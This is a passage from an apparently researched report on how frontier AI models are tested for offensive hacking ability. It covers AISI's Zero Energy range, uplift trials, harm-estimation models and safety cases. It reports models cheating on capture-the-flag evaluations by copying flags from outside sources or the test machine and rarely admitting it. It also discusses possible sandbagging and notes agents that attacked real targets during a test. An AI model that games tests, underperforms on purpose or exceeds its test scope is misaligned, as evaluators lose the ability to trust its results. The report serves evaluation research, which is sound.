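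The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. It has only seven steps but has proved harder. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and was the first model to succeed.

Of these tests, Cooling Tower comes closest to an attack like Stuxnet. Success shows that a model can work its way through a simulated control system, but not that it could damage a particular factory, which would require knowledge of that factory's equipment.

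### How results grow with the token budget

AISI's chart for The Last Ones plots steps completed against tokens used, up to 100 million. Older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens, and the best attempts reach step 32.

If an agent's score has stopped rising as its budget grows, the agent is stuck and a larger budget would probably not help. But if the score is still rising at the limit, it depends on where the testers stopped. A low budget therefore understates the abilities of the strongest models most, and makes the gap between old and new models look smaller than it is.

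The software around the model also affects the result. The blogger thinkingaides, in *Security Jujitsu*, praises an AISI cyber study for using minimal software and standard token budgets, arguing that unsophisticated attackers would do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate what a novice could get from a model, but a well-funded group would spend more and build better tools.

### How AISI hardened Zero Energy

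After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI announced the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed its design.

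The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separate groups of Windows systems, one each for corporate work, management and research. Staff log in through single sign-on, and administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The machines run security software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic.

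Each model started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. To prove this, it had to submit the hash of the main administrator's password. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an intruder can sometimes use this kind of hash in place of the password. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

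AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise". The designers had tried to make the network secure. It still had weaknesses, since otherwise no model could have succeeded, but the designers did not know in advance which weaknesses remained or whether they led to the goal, so a model could not succeed by working out an intended solution.

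This makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable attack route.

### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
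| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would achieve such a run about 5 per cent of the time. Even that rate would be high compared with the six in ten that the best version of Mythos Preview had achieved on a weakly defended network.

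The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for short tasks would have stopped that run about 3 per cent of the way through. Tokens cost roughly $2.30 per million, so the cost would deter few attackers who had access to such a model without its safeguards. In one real intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 19 times as many tokens as the median run used.

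AISI ran all 12 tests of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The tests took long enough that several must have run at the same time. An attacker could likewise run copies of the model against several organisations at once.

The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September, before AISI announced the range. A failed forecast by specialists is better evidence of fast progress than surprise after the event, but AISI presumably made the forecast for the network it meant to build, and the network it used had an error that helped the models.

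### What the models built for themselves

AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired others. The work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems and the analysis of network protocols (the rules by which machines exchange data). According to The Jakarta Post, AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and called it "original and experimental security research".

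In most tests of separate skills, the model is given a flaw and has to write an exploit for it. Zero Energy bears more directly on cyber weapon design because the models had to work out what kind of tool they needed and then make it. They also had to make the tools work together, which is closer to how NotPetya's makers worked.

This result should be interpreted cautiously. Earlier ranges had an attack route built into them, so a model could often succeed with existing tools and had less need to invent any. AISI also ran the tests without internet access, so the models could not download tools they lacked and may have had no option but to write them. A tool that is new to a range may also closely resemble one that specialists already use.

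The tools were also for breaking into the network and moving through it. The task did not require a payload that destroys data or a program that spreads unattended between organisations. A model that can improvise tools for an intrusion could probably also write a simple payload, but Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether it could design something like Stuxnet.

Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The results best fit the second half of the threshold's definition, which covers new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, carried out from a general goal. The models received only a goal and devised their own approach. How well defended the target was depends on the test's limitations.

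### The limits of the test

AISI devotes much of its technical report to these limitations. Some made the task easier than a real attack would be.

First, the tests ran with the models' safeguards off. A member of the public who asked the released version of either model to attack a network would face refusals, filters and account checks, and would have to get past these or obtain a model without them.

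The network also had no security operations centre, the team that watches for alerts in many large organisations. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. This is probably the most important gap, because a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice something in a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra, and nearly two days in a typical run of GPT-6 Astra. Agents that experiment to learn how a system behaves are also likely to cause errors and odd traffic, as ARTEX's agents did.

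AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data, because they did not work well in the simulated set-up. These protections include Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. This matters because the models' goal was to obtain a login secret. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, which is less unrealistic because many real organisations are two months behind on updates.

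The router error may have helped the models most. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. According to the technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services directly. AISI calls this starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The models still had no login details and had to defeat the internal defences, but the test does not show that they could have got in from outside.

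GPT-5.6 Sol probably faced the same error. If so, the error alone can't explain the result, because an easier starting position was not enough for the older model. The gap between the generations therefore remains, though the task's absolute difficulty is uncertain.

Obtaining one administrator's credential is also a narrow goal. It would give an intruder great power over the research systems, but a spy would still have to find valuable files and remove them unnoticed, and a saboteur would have to do lasting damage despite backups.

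Zero Energy differs from most real companies in other ways too. It is small and runs entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on outside cloud services to manage logins. It also has no real users and no forgotten old systems. Some of these differences make the network harder for the models to attack, because real employees fall for deceptive emails and reuse passwords, and old systems often have unrepaired flaws.

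The tests had other limitations, so the models may be capable of more than they showed. AISI thinks they might have done better with more capable supporting software, more money to spend or human guidance, and it did not test how much they would help a human attacker. The models also had no internet access, whereas a real attacker could go online to look up documentation and download tools. AISI had tightened its rules because agents in an earlier test had taken action against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

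AISI concludes that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' skill, since they did these things and might do more with better support, but wrong about their success rate. They succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on a network that nobody was watching, with the first stage skipped, and that rate could fall a long way against an organisation with a good security team.

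AISI plans to repair the network's isolation and to test models from two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. Mathur reports that AISI wants to study separately how models gain access and what they can do once they have it. The evidence on Zero Energy so far comes from a single developer's models, but AISI expects to test models from other companies too.

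### How the National Cyber Security Centre reads the result

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published his own assessment on the same day, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and that they gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

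He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

This is a reasonable inference, and more useful than asking whether AI can defeat a perfect defence. Many organisations have no team watching their networks at night, so for them the absence of defenders in Zero Energy is only a minor limitation. The word "some" does not specify how large the share is, and AISI's test cannot measure it. The NCSC helped to review the range, so its assessment is informed but not fully independent.

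Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also wanted them to repair vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, and take offline any system that doesn't need internet access or that nobody can scan, update or monitor. Most of this advice would also have helped against NotPetya, and Haigh acknowledged that only its urgency was new.

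### An open-weight model on multi-stage attacks

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is open-weight, unlike the Astra models AISI tested, whose developer can monitor and block its customers. In October 2026 Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

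During the simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 gained access to protected services, set up alternative connections to move through the network, and coordinated work on several machines. It refused none of the offensive tasks, so an attacker might not need to retrain it to remove refusals. However, Irregular's testers may have worded their requests in a way that made refusal less likely.

GPT-6 Astra's score of nine out of ten on CyScenarioBench came from a separate set of tests, so the two scores give only a rough idea of the gap. In both, a scenario also counts as completed after a single success. Irregular measured an average success rate of 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, less than half Astra's average.

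GLM-5.3 comes much closer to a leading closed model at the single skill of developing exploits. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos model. Open-weight models may gain this skill sooner than the ability to plan a long attack and recover from mistakes, but these two comparisons can't establish that because they involve different closed models.

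NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Haigh used a similar lag of four to six months to predict that open-weight models would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. That lag would end between January and March 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. But in July AISI had cautioned that its estimates of the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Zero Energy suggests that the Astra models have made another. The gap had also narrowed since AISI's 2025 tests, which put it at six to ten months, so the lag could be shorter or longer than Haigh expects.

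## How test scores are turned into estimates of harm

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy show what the model can do on one simulated network, but not how many more attacks would succeed if criminals had the model, or how much damage those attacks would cause. Some of the rules and policies described earlier depend on such harm. California's law refers to $1 billion in damage, and Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

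The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why companies rarely set thresholds for harm itself. Such thresholds would directly address the outcome that matters, but estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply them reliably. Thresholds could instead use training compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Most companies therefore set thresholds for capability, and someone still has to judge what harm a given capability would lead to.

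### Google DeepMind's cost framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is that AI could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. These stages take so much skilled labour that few groups attempt them. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, except that their basket contains typical attacks.

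To fill it, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's threat intelligence group and its security company Mandiant. They chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and denial of service, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the expensive stages. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 damaging attacks, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, and estimated how many days a median expert at Google would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the time into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

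| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the weapon | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final effect | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling infected machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Preparing the weapon cost $206,700 on average, or about five months of one expert's work. This supports the view that AI could save attackers the most on weapon design. But a single case can change the averages greatly. Achieving the final effect cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The original estimates also came from only one or two experts per attack, all of whom worked for Google.

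Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from the company Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models could not learn the answers in training. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy, four of the 28 medium and one of the 12 hard.

The model's success rate was 40 per cent on avoiding detection and attribution, 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. The malware tasks included writing attack programs and their supporting infrastructure. The model often got command syntax wrong, fell back on generic strategies or repeated small variations of a failed attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that AI at the time mainly added speed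 and scale to attacks.

These scores are out of date. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, it grew about 19-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. The list of bottlenecks should stay accurate for longer, because it describes what attacks require from people working without AI.

The last step, turning test scores into estimates of an attacker's savings, is the weakest. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted a score for how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, but they published success rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings. Measuring the savings requires watching people do the work, because a model that solves 30 per cent of malware challenges does not make malware 30 per cent cheaper. It might write nearly all of a program in minutes but leave a fault that takes an expert a week to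 find.

### Trials with human attackers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Amazon's safety framework lists controlled uplift trials as a way to measure the "material uplift" in its threshold. Few researchers have run such trials for cyberattacks.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study in which Meta tested how much its Llama 3 405B model helped 62 employees with hacking. Half were offensive security experts and half were technical staff without that background. Each person worked for an hour with a search engine, then for an hour with both a search engine and the model. Comparing each person's results across the two hours avoids differences in skill between groups. But everyone got the model second, so practice could have improved their results or tiredness could have worsened them, and the design can't separate either effect from the model's.

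A randomised trial avoids this problem. AISI commissioned one from RAND, an American research organisation, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills. Participants attempted three attack chains covering network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

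Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. These differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

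Suppose 40 novices attempted a task with AI and 40 without it, and 38 per cent of the first group finished, compared with 20 per cent of the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gain would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points. This result would be weak evidence either that AI helped or that it didn't. A true gain of 18 points, the difference observed, could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

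Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. That could increase the number of attackers even if each one remained fairly unskilled. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and two-fifths of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial tested the models with their safeguards on, so a model without them might have helped more.

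The results were out of date before RAND published them in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running versions of Sonnet and Opus available in April, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

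No novices took part in this second study, so it doesn't measure how many would manage to install the agent, choose a target and keep going. But it shows that a trial with chatbots can greatly understate what people could do with an agent. Participants in the original trial had to understand the model's advice and carry it out themselves. The user's skill matters less with an agent because it runs the commands itself.

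The other evidence is more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one person, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five competition challenges with an AI hacking framework. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained much more than weaker ones, the opposite of what RAND found. But the teams were not randomly assigned, so those that used agents may have differed in other ways.

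Researchers have studied uplift more often in biology than in hacking. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists at least seven studies of biological or chemical risks with human participants. In one, 57 novices working on computers were about four times as accurate with AI. In another, 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory, and AI produced no significant gain on the main measure. The contrast suggests that uplift on an exercise may not carry over to real work. This concern is weaker for hacking, because real attacks also take place on computers, but a live network has defenders and unexpected conditions that an exercise lacks.

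### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Even a perfect trial would measure only how much better people attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the resulting harm in dollars. Their models, built at the research organisation SaferAI, start from this formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

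An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose 200 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, and each successful attack causes $500,000 of damage. An attack has three steps: getting in, building a tool that works on the target, and spreading through the network. AI raises the chance of succeeding at one of these steps by 20 percentage points.

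| Invented case | Get in | Build tool | Spread | Whole attack | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2% | $20 million |
| AI helps build the tool | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% | $60 million |
| AI helps attackers get in | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% | $30 million |
| AI helps them spread | 40% | 10% | 70% | 2.8% | $28 million |

The same 20-point gain triples the harm if it comes at the bottleneck, but adds only 40 per cent if it comes at the easiest step. The total can therefore barely change while models improve at things attackers already do well, then jump when a model solves the hard part. If success also attracted twice as many groups, the $60 million would become $120 million.

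The uncertainty in each factor also multiplies. Suppose the true value of each of the formula's four factors could be between half and twice the estimate. If all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as $3.75 million or as high as $960 million, rather than $60 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and an equally confident range would be about $15 million to $240 million. But the errors are probably not independent, since an expert who overrates AI likely does so for every factor.

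Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they first used incident data and expert review to estimate the harm without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws that researchers had reported for rewards.

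Nine human experts estimated each factor for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their differences and answered again. The full exercise required 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them. Each draw used only one expert's answers, so that expert's optimism or pessimism carried through all the factors.

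In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm rose when attackers used the AI available in late 2025, and phishing had the largest increase. Expected harm rose further when attackers had a model that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios.

The simulated experts gave lower estimates for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, on the grounds that AI might mislead skilled attackers. Part of the drop may come from the method, because their ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX a year later also makes it harder to believe that AI mostly hinders capable spies.

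The link between benchmark tasks and criminals' behaviour is the most doubtful part of the estimates. There are no data on how many more people would attempt ransomware if a model could solve a given task, so the experts had to guess. Some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. One person gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. Models have also since solved all the Cybench tasks that Anthropic uses, so half of the scale can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

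Some assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the model with no working safeguards and that defenders don't respond. Other choices may lower the estimates, because the experts estimated average damage and could easily have given too little weight to a rare disaster like NotPetya.

The models also sort attackers by skill, which may be becoming a poor guide to risk. Anthropic found in its misuse data that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20. The riskier attackers often stood out because they used AI for harder stages of an attack, such as finding accounts inside a network. A model that assigns each kind of attacker a fixed set of abilities would miss much of this change.

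Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The models are more useful for comparing steps within an attack, because many of the errors affect both sides of the comparison.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, avoid a numerical estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear power, aviation and the railways use them. The template is for a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to add much cyber risk, even without safeguards. It has four steps:

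1. State the main claim, that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Divide the risk into cases, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and start with those that require the least skill.
3. Choose test tasks that stand for each case, and set a score the model must not reach.
4. Run the tests, and show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

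In one case in the template, a technical person without security training attacks critical infrastructure by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The developer would have to show that the model can't raise that person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Capture-the-flag tasks stand in for the real attack, so the developer also needs evidence of how people at both levels score without the model. A model that can't help in the easiest cases probably can't help in the harder ones.

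At each step, the developer must also list the ways the argument could fail. The developer might have chosen tasks that its model happens to be bad at. A state could use private data on vulnerabilities to train the model further than the testers could. New kinds of attack might cause harm before anyone notices them, so the template requires monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer would have strong commercial reasons not to use that plan, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model.

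This makes a developer's reasoning much easier to check than a table of scores. But the argument works only if the model fails the tests, and the strongest models no longer fail. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI could not plausibly argue that Astra is too weak to help an apprentice. It has to argue instead that safeguards stop attackers from using the ability, which requires different evidence. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model could hardly make that argument, because users can remove the safeguards.

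Goemans and colleagues rejected a numerical limit on risk because it would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. Murray and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Numbers do seem useful for this and for choosing which step to defend first. But they are a poor basis for a legal limit while estimates can differ by a factor of ten, because one estimator could place a model far below the limit and another could place the same model far above it.

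### Whether defence cancels the harm

All these methods mainly estimate what attackers gain. The RAND trial included no defenders with AI, and Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence for later work. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone else has already weighed the benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The results are therefore closer to estimates of gross harm than of net harm, which could be much smaller or even negative.

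Optimists argue that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Software makers also have advantages, including access to the full source code and the chance to test a product before anyone uses it. Google DeepMind (2025) emphasised AI's potential to automate defences and fix vulnerabilities when it announced its framework for measuring attacks. The DARPA competition and Z.ai's public ledger show that models can find many flaws in real software.

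AI can help with other defensive work too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) tested this with 58 people. With a language model's help, participants flagged fewer harmless emails as phishing and missed fewer intrusions. The study was small and covered only two tasks, but it measured people's performance directly. The British government is also trying advanced models in its own cyber defence, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

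The main counterargument is that it takes time to get a tested patch onto every affected machine after a flaw is found. The systems in DARPA's competition found more flaws than they patched, and NotPetya showed how slow organisations can be to install an available patch.

A patch can also help attackers, who can work backwards from it to the flaw, as exploit_agent did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company takes 40 days to install an update and attackers need 30 days to turn it into an exploit. The company is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure rises to 39 days, even if AI also helped the software maker write the patch sooner. To reduce that exposure, the company has to install updates faster, which may not be possible for a hospital that can't restart its equipment during the day.

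Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is one reason they left defence out. That seems likely where defenders must test and approve new tools, but it is a judgement, and Murray and colleagues did not measure how quickly either side adopts AI.

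Finding and patching software flaws also does nothing against some of the most effective attack methods. NotPetya spread mainly with stolen passwords, and phishing showed the largest increase in Murray and colleagues' models. Better email filters and login systems could reduce those risks.

In the invented example, AI raised yearly harm from $20 million to $60 million. Defenders could cancel that increase by cutting the attackers' chance of getting in from 40 to about 13 per cent. Only well-staffed organisations are likely to do that, so total harm could fall while harm to the least protected organisations rose.

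The balance may also change over time. A maker needs to repair each flaw only once, so widespread use of AI could eventually leave popular software with far fewer flaws. Until users install those repairs, attackers can exploit a growing list of known flaws. The evidence for this dangerous transition is stronger than the evidence about its outcome, because users are already slow to install repairs, while cleaner software is still a forecast.

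Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests would measure the balance between attackers and defenders more directly, but they are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how good the chosen defenders are.

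## What makes the tests misleading or dangerous to run

Any error in a test score carries over into the estimates of harm based on it. A score can be too low because the testers did not bring out everything the model could do, or too high because the model got the answer without solving the problem or because the target was easier than a real one. A single test can have both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

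### Why a score can be too low

Testers call it elicitation when they try to bring out a model's full ability through its tools, instructions, number of attempts and token budget. The effect of the budget is the easiest to measure. AISI found that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its suite of short cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Under the limit of 2.5 million that AISI uses for time horizons, the models would have seemed unable to solve these.

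A small token budget also makes progress look slower. According to The Decoder, AISI found that the cyber time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days when models could use 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days on a smaller budget. AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the tester's budget. Progress was also uneven, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, advises evaluators to use large budgets for recent models.

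More tokens can't help when the best models already solve every task in a suite. They solve all the Cybench tasks that Anthropic uses and nearly all of AISI's time-horizon suite. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers typically respond by making harder versions or finding new tasks. This work can be slow, and models may soon solve the new tasks too. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run.

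A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested, which developers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum recommends ruling out both sandbagging and refusals before treating a low score as a lack of ability. To check for sandbagging, testers can vary the wording of a task and compare the model's results across different kinds of test. A model that fails easy puzzles but solves hard ones of the same type would deserve a closer look.

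There is much less evidence that test awareness distorts hacking scores than there is for token budgets. After agents attacked real targets during a test in July 2026, AISI investigated whether the agents had believed the scenario was fictional, and its *Incident Report* calls the findings so far mixed. Test awareness could also raise scores, because a model that takes everything for an exercise may attack more freely than it would for a real user.

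Asking a model is unlikely to settle whether it recognised a test. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had broken a test's rules described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention the violation in their written reasoning. There is little reason to expect more reliable answers about whether they had recognised the test.

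### Why a score can be too high

Many capture-the-flag tasks come from past competitions, and players often publish their solutions, so a model may have seen a solution in training or may look one up during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1. The agents solved 14.4 per cent of the tasks in a well-known public set, but only 6.3 per cent of those in live competitions. With a web search tool, one agent's score on the public set rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. Its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of these the agent copied the secret string from an outside source.

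The live competitions may have been harder, so leaks need not explain the whole gap between 14.4 and 6.3 per cent. In *AICrypto* (2025), a set of cryptography tests, official solutions were online for 85 of the 150 puzzles, but models did no better on those than on the other 65, and tended to do worse. This is evidence against a large effect from training data, so looking up answers during a test may be a bigger problem than remembering them, at least for some kinds of puzzle.

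*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by 22 more recent models on 23 Cybench tasks. The models had internet access, and in the first round nobody told them not to cheat. Cheating meant searching for published solutions or looking for the answer on the test machine itself. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating.

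GPT-5.4 solved only two tasks without cheating in the first round, but it solved nine when the researchers told it to work out the solution itself. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight to 20. Under the strictest instructions, the average score without cheating for all models was about 34 per cent. The first round's results therefore overstated what the models could do by about seven percentage points. This is less than the 15-point gap between scores with and without cheating in that round, because some models had taken a shortcut on tasks they could have solved anyway.

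Instructions alone did not stop the cheating. It fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest wording. Kouremetis and colleagues consider it safer to block internet access, isolate the test machine and use unpublished tasks.

AISI also found cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules, in its own cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. The three GPT figures are too close to rank. The rates count attempts rather than successes, and AISI thinks its automated monitor missed some attempts.

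AISI's staff manually review the transcripts behind every published capability result, and the institute knows of no case where successful cheating inflated a result. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) also argues for examining records of individual runs, because benchmark-wide statistics can't show whether a model earned a particular success.

AISI's ranges have had no security team, and transcripts can't show what one would have done. It is hard to say how much the absence of a team raises the scores, because that depends on how good the team would have been. The effect of automatic defences is easier to measure, and on ExploitGym they stopped about four-fifths of the working exploits.

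Simple networks also raise scores. On PACEbench, agents did worse when some of the machines had no flaw. *RangeFactory* (2026) places each of 287 attack chains in four network settings, so testers can separate the difficulty of the attack from that of the network. But it allows each model only one attempt of at most an hour per range. GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days on Zero Energy, so this limit can make scores too low.

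### A joint exercise on test methods

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by several governments to find out how much the choice of method matters. The participants belong to an international network of AI safety institutes and similar offices, and came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

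For the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, which they call Model E and Model F. They used the 40 tasks in Cybench and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. Each model normally had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, a command line and a tool for running Python programs. The testers then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | What they tried | Effect on success |
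|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F barely changed |
| Token limit | 2.5 and 5 million, with other limits simulated | Almost no gain beyond 1 million |
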